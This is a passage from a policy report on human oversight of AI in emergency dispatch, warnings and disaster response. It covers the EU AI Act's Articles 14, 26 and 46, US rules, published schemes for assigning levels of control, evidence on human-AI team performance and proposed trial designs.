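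Annex III does not list general early warning as high-risk, but SAPEA is inconsistent about this. It notes that the annex leaves out early warning, situational awareness and risk prediction unless they directly affect dispatch or public benefits, yet in a worked example it applies the high-risk rules to a French-based company's service for flood warning and damage assessment in Germany. The Commission's later draft supports leaving such systems out. A European system that used AI to send earthquake alerts to millions of phones would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules, while a program that advised one dispatcher would have to meet all of them. There is good reason to regulate dispatch software, because it ranks individuals for scarce help. But a warning system can fail far more people at once, as Android's weak alerts in Turkey showed.

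Under the draft, the Commission treats several components as one system if together they influence a listed decision. An AI agent in an operations centre that summarised reports, checked road closures and chose where to send ambulances would therefore be high-risk as a whole, even if its summaries alone would not be. The draft is less clear about evacuation. It suggests that first response services may include organisations that carry out search, rescue and evacuations, so software that sends out rescue boats could be high-risk. Software that only advises a mayor to order residents out probably isn't, because it doesn't dispatch anyone.

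### Gas, water and other infrastructure

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies only if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. AI that only improves efficiency or convenience doesn't count unless its failure would create such a danger.

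AI that closed a district's gas supply after an earthquake would fit this definition, but AI that scheduled routine meter readings would not. Point 2 doesn't cover railways, because separate EU law governs their safety, so it would not make automatic train braking high-risk.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text with amendments up to July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. After the Tempe crash, for example, a provider could reasonably foresee that a bored operator will look at a phone.

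Oversight must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both. The fourth paragraph lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to a dispatcher whose software ranks waiting patients.

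| The overseer must be able to | For example, the dispatcher |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Knows which patients nobody has tested it on, and notices when it stops processing calls |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remembers that staff tend to accept the ranking |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows that an orange mark means low confidence |
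| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Sends the ambulance to a different patient |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Turns it off without losing the queue of calls |

The article requires that people be able to do these things, but doesn't specify how well they must do them. It sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum span of control. The duty on automation bias is especially weak, because being aware of the bias may not prevent it. In the Pakistani trial, faulty advice misled even physicians who had trained to question AI. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if it misses many errors, but would need evidence from the service concerned.

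### What the emergency service must do

Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers deployers, such as an ambulance service that uses a high-risk AI system. The service must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system and report serious incidents. If it finds a serious risk, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the regulator. It must generally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

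The word "authority" in the article matters in a control room because a dispatcher who needs a supervisor's permission to depart from the software's ranking may be unable to oversee the software, even if competent and well trained. "Support" should matter as much during a storm, when one person may face more cases than anyone could judge, but the article gives no staffing figure.

Deployers must also tell people when a system on the Annex III list makes or helps to make decisions about them. The Act doesn't specify how to do this when someone is calling about a cardiac arrest. A public notice issued beforehand would avoid taking time during the call, but it is uncertain whether this would satisfy the law.

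An emergency service that set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank emergency calls would normally become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties too. Under the July amendments, the chatbot's original developer must supply technical documentation and warn of known failures, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

### Whether a machine may act alone

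Article 14 does not explicitly prohibit human-out-of-the-loop systems, although SAPEA writes that it "explicitly prohibits" them for high-risk uses, even when time is short. The article doesn't use the language of loops, and any prohibition would have to be implied by its requirements.

Two of these requirements support SAPEA. People must be able to monitor the system while it is in use and to disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation", neither of which is possible unless someone is watching.

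Other parts of the article point towards a looser rule. Oversight has to fit a system's level of autonomy, which implies that high-risk systems may have different levels. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that oversight should include, where appropriate, built-in limits that people set in advance and the system can't override.

Article 14(5) is the clearest evidence that the Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for police and border control. The legislators therefore knew how to require approval before action, but did so only for this use, which has nothing to do with dispatch. This shows that a person may supervise the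 system instead of approving each action, but it doesn't settle whether the system may run with no person overseeing it.

| Dispatch software | SAPEA's reading | Looser reading |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes an ambulance; a dispatcher approves | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sends it unless a dispatcher objects in time | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sends it at once; a dispatcher watches and can recall it | Allowed | Allowed |
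| Sends it at once; nobody watches, but staff set limits and review the results weekly | Forbidden | Possibly allowed |

The two readings differ only in the last row, where SAPEA has the better argument. A weekly review can improve a system, but it is hard to call that oversight of the system while it is in use. But SAPEA goes too far if, in saying that the law "rules out fully autonomous decision-making", it means that a person must take part in each decision. The text allows the third arrangement, in which software decides and acts, as long as the dispatcher can really follow what is happening and has time to turn the ambulance round.

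The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines partly support this. They list a wildfire system that automatically triggers a dispatch as a high-risk example, and they explain that high-risk doesn't mean prohibited. But they also describe that system as supporting staff without replacing their decisions, so the example is ambiguous. The draft is about classification, and guidance on Article 14 is still to come. The European Commission (2026) acknowledges in the general part of the guidelines that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed them as drafts after the July amendments.

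The General Data Protection Regulation also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them, though national law can authorise such decisions with safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. A court could conceivably apply the same reasoning to a patient's risk score. Swedish dispatchers usually followed the risk scores they were given, so the rule might still cover a score even if a dispatcher makes the final choice.

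### Exceptions for emergencies and armed forces

Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements. Article 46 lets a national regulator authorise a system for a limited time while that assessment is still under way, but only for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life, health or key infrastructure. If there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, civil protection authorities may start using the system without authorisation, provided they request it during or after use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

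This derogation concerns the procedure and does not suspend Article 14. The regulator may authorise the system only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements, including human oversight. A flood agency could therefore use Article 46 to bring in a new dispatch tool overnight, but not to run it without human oversight. Discarding the tool's results would also achieve little once the agency had sent out boats based on them.

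The exemption for armed forces is much wider. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover air defence. SAPEA worries that governments could also claim the exemption when responding to a terrorist attack or a chemical or nuclear incident, by treating it as a national security matter. However, according to the Act's explanatory text, a military system falls under the Act if someone uses it, even temporarily, for civilian or humanitarian purposes. An army drone lent to a rescue service would lose its exemption, though that alone would not make it high-risk.

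### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The table combines the new dates with the earlier ones in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
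|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans on particular practices; the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including emergency calls and dispatch |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including some medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

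No emergency service has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26 yet. Triage software that qualifies as a medical device may have until August 2028. Under the rule in the last row, a fire service that already uses a dispatch program, or buys the same model before December 2027, may not have to meet the high-risk rules until August 2030 unless the design changes significantly. If the program was never intended for public authorities, as might be true of one made for private ambulance companies, there is no final deadline.

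The duty on AI literacy already applies, though in a weaker form since July. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to guarantee any particular level of it.

Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt points out. An AI agent that answers the phone must make clear that it is a machine unless this is obvious. Organisations must also disclose when AI has written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. So an agency that publishes AI-written flood advice has a small legal incentive to have someone review it first.

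### How far crisis tools fall short

SAPEA compared crisis tools with the high-risk requirements and found gaps under every heading it listed.

| Requirement | Gap |
|---|---|
| Risk management | No continuous assessment or monitoring after launch |
| Data | Often incomplete, biased or poorly documented |
| Transparency | Many models are hard to inspect |
| Human oversight | Not consistently implemented or tested under stress |
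| Technical documentation | Often informal or proprietary |
| Conformity assessment | Not yet in place for most tools |

The gap in human oversight is the most serious for emergency work, because an arrangement that works on a quiet day can fail in a disaster. Waymo's system of confirmation requests worked during smaller power cuts, but a larger one later overwhelmed its staff. A stress test would give overseers a disaster's workload, plant errors in the software's output and count how many they caught.

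SAPEA doesn't cite a survey or tests of named products for these gaps, so the table is best read as its experts' judgement. Some of the tools it mentions, such as damage mapping from satellite images and language models that help write reports, may not be high-risk under the Commission's draft, in which case their developers would have no legal duty to close the gaps. SAPEA recommends audits with stress tests and deliberate attacks, and a shared EU toolkit for compliance. Emergency services could require such tests in their contracts without waiting for 2027.

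### American rules

The main US federal rules come from an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office to federal agencies. It classes AI as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees those decisions. It presumes that AI is high-impact when used for safety-critical functions in areas such as dams, emergency services and traffic control.

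Agencies had a year to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and arrange suitable human oversight. Where practicable, the systems also needed a fail-safe. Agencies had to stop using any that didn't comply, although their chief AI officers could grant waivers. Like Article 14, the memorandum didn't specify how much control humans must have. As a federal agency, the National Weather Service would have to judge whether its AI translations of flood warnings are high-impact.

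The memorandum did not cover Kerr County's alerts or Seattle's dispatchers, because counties and cities run those services themselves. The EU's AI Act would not normally protect callers in Seattle either, because the system is used outside the EU, even though the company behind the city's prompts is Danish. No binding federal rule appears to set how much control people must keep over AI in a 911 centre, and guidance from professional bodies such as NENA is voluntary. Federal rules also do not seem to limit how long an AI agent may take to pass a 911 caller to a person, although California sets such a limit for robotaxi companies' hotlines.

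## Comparing the cases and finding the missing evidence

The law requires human oversight of some emergency AI without specifying how much, so services and companies still have to choose a level of control. Their past choices follow some patterns. The table compares ten decisions by how much time people have, how often the decision comes up, and how much harm a delay or a mistake can cause.

| Decision | Time available | How often | Cost of delay | Cost of a wrong action | Can anyone undo it? |
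|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing a Patriot missile | About a minute | Few shots, but constant radar tracking | A missile may hit people below | Friendly aircrew die | Only by aborting in flight |
| Braking a test car | Seconds | Many times a trip | A collision | A needless hard stop | Usually |
| Sending a robotaxi across a dark junction | Seconds to minutes | Thousands in one outage | A blocked street | A collision | No |
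| Giving a defibrillator shock | Seconds | Once in most rescuers' lives | Survival falls every minute | A useless shock | No |
| Choosing one or two readers for a mammogram | Days | Tens of thousands in one trial | Small | A missed cancer | Partly, at the next screening |
| Sending an earthquake alert | Seconds | A few dozen a year | No warning near the epicentre | Fright and lost trust | No, but a correction can follow |
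| Ordering a flood evacuation | Usually hours | Rarely in any one county | People drown | Deaths on the road, emptied hospitals | Slowly |
| Choosing who gets the next ambulance | Minutes | Routinely | Every patient waits longer | The sicker patient waits | Sometimes |
| Steering a search robot | Seconds to minutes | Many times a mission | A later rescue | A stuck robot or a missed area | Usually |
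| Dividing buses between two flooded districts | Hours | Rarely | Fewer people get out | People in greater danger stay behind | Rarely |

The next table covers what a person can add, whether values conflict, who had control, and what evidence there is about the result.

| Decision | What the person knows that the machine doesn't | Do values conflict? | Level used | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
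| Patriot missile | Very little without working communications | Yes, troops' safety against pilots' | Approval or veto; accounts differ | Investigations of two incidents |
| Test car | What is visible through the windscreen | Little | On the loop | One crash investigation, simulator studies |
| Robotaxi | How people usually behave at such a junction | Yes, caution against a clear street | In the loop for some crossings | Company and city records of one outage |
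| Defibrillator | Whether anyone is touching the patient | Little | Device decides; rescuer may control the timing | Heart-rhythm libraries, patient trials, a manikin study |
| Mammogram readers | Nothing at this step | Little | Out of the loop | A large randomised trial |
| Earthquake alert | Nothing in time | Little | Out of the loop | Operating records |
| Flood evacuation | Roads, shelters, care homes | Yes | People decide | Official inquiries |
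| Next ambulance | Distance, conditions at the scene | Sometimes | In the loop | One randomised trial |
| Search robot | The purpose of the mission | Yes, in choosing whom to reach first | Robot steers; person confirms sightings | Test-course runs, simulations |
| Buses | Local history, what officials have promised | Yes | People decide | Arguments, no comparison |

### What goes with each level of control

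Lack of time is the clearest reason to let a machine act without approval. Earthquake alerts and fully automatic defibrillators do so because waiting for a person's approval would lose most of the benefit. Lack of time doesn't explain the mammogram case, since the images could easily wait a day for someone to decide how many radiologists should read them. The number of decisions is a more important reason there, and letting the machine choose is tolerable because at least one radiologist still reads every image.

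People tend to keep the decision when they have their own information and enough time to use it. An official ordering an evacuation may know that a bridge is closed, and a dispatcher may know that a patient is lying in the snow. The main exception is the Patriot crews, who could stop a launch but had almost nothing to judge it by. When values conflict, people usually decide, or at least choose the rule the software applies.

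These patterns describe what organisations did, not necessarily what they should have done. Investigators studied several of the cases because people had died, so failures of supervision are probably overrepresented. Randomised trials of screening, ambulance dispatch and public defibrillators involved real patients, but only the screening trial compared two amounts of human checking.

Two Swedish programs, one for screening and one for ambulance dispatch, both score people's risk so that scarce staff can go where they are most needed. The screening program allocated radiologists by itself, while dispatchers could reject the ambulance program's score and probably chose worse when they did. Part of this difference is reasonable, because every woman screened still has her image read, whereas a patient the model ranks second has to wait. But the dispatchers' knowledge of distance and the scene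 is a weak reason to give them the final choice, because they had already used it to exclude unsuitable cases.

A siren on a flash-flood river also resembles an earthquake alert. Sensors detect the hazard, everyone nearby hears a loud warning, and the advice takes little effort to follow. Yet ShakeAlert sends its warnings automatically, while Kerr County's new emergency coordinator planned to decide himself when to sound the sirens. A flood usually allows more time for a person to decide, but only if that person is awake. The difference may come more from history than from analysis, since seismologists designed their system for speed and the county added sirens to an existing chain of command.

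### Published schemes for assigning levels

Several recent papers propose general rules for matching tasks to levels of control. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses four modes to do this for robots and other AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

| Mode | What people do | Examples of suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Build in safety limits beforehand | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
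| Human on the loop | Watch, and take over if necessary | Predictive maintenance, steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approve each high-impact action | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and thresholds for escalation | Crisis management, disaster recovery |

They reserve crises for human command because AI may fail when events fall outside its models' assumptions, and because someone has to be politically and legally accountable for the trade-offs. They also accept that stress and overload impair human judgement, so they favour combining modes and switching between them.

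Under this scheme, "human in command" doesn't establish whether anyone must approve a particular action. Suppose an attacker disables a substation and the failure starts to spread. The scheme calls for full automation because the spread must be stopped within milliseconds, but it also calls for human command because a cyberattack has caused a large failure. Both can apply at once if people set the limits and the machine acts within them. The Patriot crews also worked within rules of engagement that other people had set.

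Sharma and Pursiainen built their scheme from earlier literature, technical standards and EU law, and did not test it in an experiment. Unlike SAPEA, they read the AI Act as allowing high-risk systems to run fully automatically, provided that people can oversee how the systems function.

*Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) relies more on data. It considers AI agents that find satellite images after a disaster and turn them into maps of floods or damage. It argues that an agent should earn each increase in autonomy by passing a test, and lose it if its performance slips.

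| What the agent does | What it must first show | Support in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds images and answers simple questions | It admits when no suitable image exists | Partial |
| Drafts a map for an analyst to edit | Accuracy, and a map of its uncertainty | Partial |
| Runs several steps, with checkpoints | Repeated success on past disasters | Short tasks only |
| Produces a finished map for approval | Agreement with analysts during silent runs | None |
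| Acts without approval | Sustained low rejection rates under supervision | Minor tasks only, such as removing cloudy images |

The last column comes from their analysis of twelve published benchmark studies. Only one of the twelve repeated its runs to see whether an agent gave the same answer twice. Repetition matters because an agent that is right 80% of the time on a task has only a 33% chance of being right five times in a row, if the runs are independent. Three of the studies included questions that the data could not answer, such as how far a flood extends under thick cloud. None of the twelve measured whether the agents' confidence matched their accuracy.

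Models that did better on answerable questions were not always more cautious on unanswerable ones. In one benchmark, the model that solved the most answerable tasks recognised only 17% of the unanswerable ones, while another model recognised 90%. In a disaster benchmark, the best of five agents fell further behind an expert's sequence of steps as tasks got longer, from 7 percentage points on tasks with two or three steps to 56 points on those with eleven or more. These scores are dated because stronger models are now available, but those models still need to be tested on whether they report when they lack the information to answer.

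The benchmarks also tested only agents. They can show that an agent isn't ready to work alone, but not whether an analyst who has to approve its maps would catch their mistakes. Angelidis and colleagues warn that approval becomes a rubber stamp if the analyst doesn't see the evidence behind a long chain of steps.

*ClinGuard* (2026) proposes a similar progression for administrative work in health care, such as finding patients a place in a nursing facility. The software starts by drafting actions that nobody carries out, then acts with human approval, and finally handles a few low-risk tasks alone. Near misses, slow responses or unusual patterns of agreement automatically return it to human review. This is sensible on an ordinary day, but in a disaster it could send staff too many cases when they are busiest, much as Waymo's cars did when the traffic lights failed.

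*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) contains the rule closest to public warnings. It suggests letting software issue local pre-alerts or move supplies into position when uncertainty and possible harm are both low. The paper leaves this to future work and identifies defining those boundaries as the main research problem.

Other schemes rest on judgement too. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a literature review, divides what AI may do into informing, recommending and executing, but warns that these aren't a universal scale of risk, because the consequences depend on factors such as the setting and whether the action can be reversed. It describes its own scheme as unvalidated. Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for documenting oversight in four examples: hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery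 and medical diagnosis. The template helped them find unclear responsibilities, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm, and none of the examples involved a disaster.

SAPEA uses an older method, dating back to work by Paul Fitts in 1951, of listing what humans, machines and AI each do better. It bases its list of tasks that AI should not be given on this comparison. Such lists need frequent revision because AI improves while people's abilities hardly change. They also give little information about what happens when a person and a machine share a task.

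### Whether adding a person helps

Researchers in other fields have often measured how well humans and AI perform together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, which allows comparison between tasks. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

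| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, mostly without generative AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | 0.64 better (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 better (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse (0.07 to 0.39) | 0.35 worse (0.18 to 0.52) |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The Swedish ambulance trial suggested the same pattern, though its figure for the model alone was an estimate.

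The 2024 analysis also suggests that adding a person helps when that person is better than the AI at the task. In those cases the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, requiring human approval becomes less useful as AI becomes better at the task than the people approving its decisions.

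How people and AI divide the work may also matter. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few for a firm conclusion. By 2026 there were more such studies, and combinations that divided the work did better. But the studies also differed in other ways, so the division may not have caused the improvement.

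There are good reasons not to apply these averages directly to emergencies. The results varied greatly between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included the AI working alone. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the data for that analysis, while the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Most importantly, oversight can serve purposes that an average score doesn't measure. A dispatcher who doesn't improve average accuracy may still be essential if the servers fail. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when an AI fails, catching its errors, and doing better together than either would alone. The meta-analyses mainly concern the last of these.

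Some combinations of people and AI do outperform either one alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that combined more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were the most accurate because the two made different mistakes. However, the researchers pooled diagnoses that people and models had made separately, which is very different from asking one tired person to approve a machine's answer.

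*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) explains mathematically why such results don't always appear. Whether combining human and machine judgments helps depends on how accurate each is and how closely their errors match. On a range of forecasting tests, current models did not meet the conditions for a gain, and instructions designed to make their errors differ from people's had little effect. Before adding a human approver, an emergency service could count how often its staff and its software get the same past cases wrong.

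### An experiment with time pressure

Few of the pooled experiments put people under pressure close to that of an emergency. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) varied time pressure directly in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After responding, participants saw the answer from a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time. They could then change their own answer, but could not look at the faces again.

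The advice raised overall accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, and it helped most when people had seen the faces for only two seconds. They also changed their answers more often under that time pressure, in 17.7% of cases compared with 14.8% when they had ten seconds. Even with advice, people were well below the 92.3% accuracy the system would have achieved alone.

Hua and colleagues had also expected time pressure to make people accept more of the system's errors. People's accuracy on the pairs the system got wrong did fall after they saw its verdict, by 44% with two seconds and 31% with ten, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). The system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with an easier set of faces had found no significant effects.

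Doubt had a clearer effect. When the system was wrong, people who had only been guessing switched to the wrong answer a third of the time, while those who had been certain did so in fewer than 7% of cases. Approvers in a disaster will often be unsure, which suggests that a service should give them a way to recheck the evidence. The participants were paid volunteers judging photographs at home, with no danger and no queue of callers, so the size of these effects in a control room remains unknown.

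### What nobody has settled for emergencies

Five months after SAPEA's review, *What to Automate, When, and Why?* (Dert, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) still found that guidance on what to automate, when and how far "remains limited". This isn't fully independent confirmation, because Tina Comes worked on both. The table lists the main gaps and the closest evidence from elsewhere.

| Gap | Nearest evidence | Why it may not transfer |
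|---|---|---|
| The same tool at two or more levels of control | Breast screening; defibrillators on manikins; robots on a test course | Radiologists have time, and manikins and hidden objects can't be harmed |
| A surge of simultaneous cases | Waymo's power-cut backlog | Most of the cars could wait safely, but patients may not be able to |
| Failed communications | The isolated Patriot battery | One trained crew had one weapon and a rule for acting alone |
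| Rare events | Radiologists looking for uncommon cancers | They read thousands of images and later learn what they missed |
| Teams from several agencies | Patriot batteries and their command centre | An army has one chain of command, while police and hospitals do not |
| Loss of skill | Endoscopists in Poland | They practise constantly, so a decline shows within months |
| Quality of overrides | Court-case experiments; one ambulance trial | Volunteers had no emergency, and the ambulance patients were not the most urgent |

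These gaps interact. A veto that works for one alarm may fail when there are forty, and the storm that sets off those alarms may also knock out the radio. Studying each problem separately could therefore make an arrangement look safer than it is.

A low override rate in an emergency service wouldn't prove that its AI system is good, because it could equally mean that nobody is checking the system. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes software that Catalan prisons use to predict reoffending. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, yet fewer than one in five of the people it classes as high-risk reoffend.

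The same paper tests a simple remedy, which is to have people judge a case before they see the AI's assessment. In the first of two experiments, 150 volunteers in Spain judged whether defendants in three cases were guilty, with help from a fictitious AI that was wrong about the last case. Half gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and the others saw the AI's first. Across the two experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy more when it came first. Agudo and colleagues point out that public bodies usually show the machine's assessment first and then ask an official to confirm or change it. Reversing the order adds a few seconds per case, which would often be acceptable in dispatch but too long a delay for an earthquake alert.

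Dert and colleagues simulate teams in which people and AI systems gather, analyse and share information, and the degree of automation affects delay, reliability and trust. The simulation is a proof of concept, and its results depend on assumptions about how trust changes and how quickly people respond. Replacing those assumptions with evidence would require observing real teams.

Loss of skill is harder still to study. A flood officer may handle only two serious floods in a career, so no one could measure a decline from the officer's real decisions. Regular exercises without the software would provide a way to measure the decline and help prevent it.

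### Studies that services could run now

RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026) divides the field into 45 task areas across preparedness, response and recovery. Comparing just two levels of control in each would take 45 studies. Services should start with daily tasks where mistakes are easy to correct.

The safest study is a silent run, in which the software records its choices but shows them to nobody. Staff work as usual, and reviewers later examine the cases where staff and software disagreed, without knowing which made which choice. For disaster maps, Angelidis and colleagues suggest replaying past emergencies first, because public archives hold the original requests, the images available at the time and the maps that analysts delivered. They found no published replay or silent run of an AI agent for this work. According to *The role of artificial intelligence for early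 warning systems*, most warning systems in operation have not yet fully integrated AI, so many agencies can still run such a study with their staff's unaided decisions as a baseline.

Silent running shows what the AI would have done, but not how people would behave if they had to approve its choices, or whether they would stop paying attention if they only had a veto. Testing that requires a randomised comparison of approval rules. In an ambulance service, for example, software could propose which of two non-urgent patients goes first. On some shifts the ambulance would wait until a dispatcher agreed, and on others it would leave after 20 seconds unless the dispatcher objected. A dispatcher could stop a bad choice under either rule, so the trial would fit even SAPEA's strict reading of the AI Act.

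The number of cases such a trial needs depends on how large a difference it is looking for. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates under the two rules, the approximate number in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The Swedish figures are 68.3% for staff with the score and an estimated 71.8% if the model decided the confident cases. A trial would need about 2,700 decisions in each group, or 5,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than four times the size of the Swedish trial. Assigning whole shifts to each group would raise the number further, because decisions on the same shift tend to be alike. Several ambulance services would have to take part, but the decisions come up often enough to make this realistic.

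Exercises can test conditions that would be too dangerous to try on real callers. Organisers could plant errors, raise the workload and cut a communications link halfway through. They should time each decision and count both the errors that staff catch and the correct outputs that they wrongly reject. According to the formula, organisers need about 95 planted errors per rule to tell whether staff catch 60% of errors under one rule and 40% under another. That means 19 exercises with five errors each for each rule, and somewhat more in practice because answers from the same team tend to be similar. Putting all 95 errors into a single exercise would be cheaper but would teach staff to expect a mistake in every message.

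Shared incident reports would add cases that no organiser thought of. A useful report would record the level of control in force, what the person could see, how long they had and what they did. The reports should also cover near misses and successful overrides, since failures alone can't show how often a check works. Services would also need to publish the total number of cases, so that readers can tell whether ten bad overrides came from twenty decisions or twenty thousand. SAPEA's policy options include shared platforms for knowledge about crisis AI. Contracts could also require vendors to contribute figures they now treat as secret.

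### Why rare disasters need simulation

Suppose researchers want to compare flood sirens that sound automatically with sirens that need an official's approval. They expect the warning to arrive in time in 80% of floods with automatic sirens and 60% with approval. The formula gives about 80 floods in each group, far fewer than the ambulance trial needs, because the expected difference is much larger. But a county that has a dangerous flood once every ten years would need 1,600 years to reach 160 floods. A hundred counties together would need 16 years, and they would probably replace the software several times in that period. Neighbouring counties also flood in the same storms, so their results would not be fully independent.

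Rare errors take even longer to measure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one alert in 1,000 is false, a warning system would have to send about 3,000 alerts with no false ones. At the rate ShakeAlert has sent alerts since 2019, that would take more than a century.

Simulation can produce 160 floods in a few weeks, including some worse than any on record. It can also give two teams exactly the same flood, which never happens with real floods. But SAPEA points out that researchers can check a weather forecast against what happened, whereas questions about human behaviour often have no such clear answer. People in an exercise know that no lives are at risk, and a simulated official may respond more promptly than a real one woken in the night.

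Researchers can test for this by simulating routine work first. An ambulance service could run the same comparison of approval rules in a simulator and on real calls, then check whether the simulator predicted how often staff objected and how often they were right. If its predictions were wrong for ordinary nights, the simulator would be a poor guide to a flood. Even if they were accurate, researchers would still need exercises with real crews, some of them unannounced and at night, to check how people respond to a disaster they aren't expecting.
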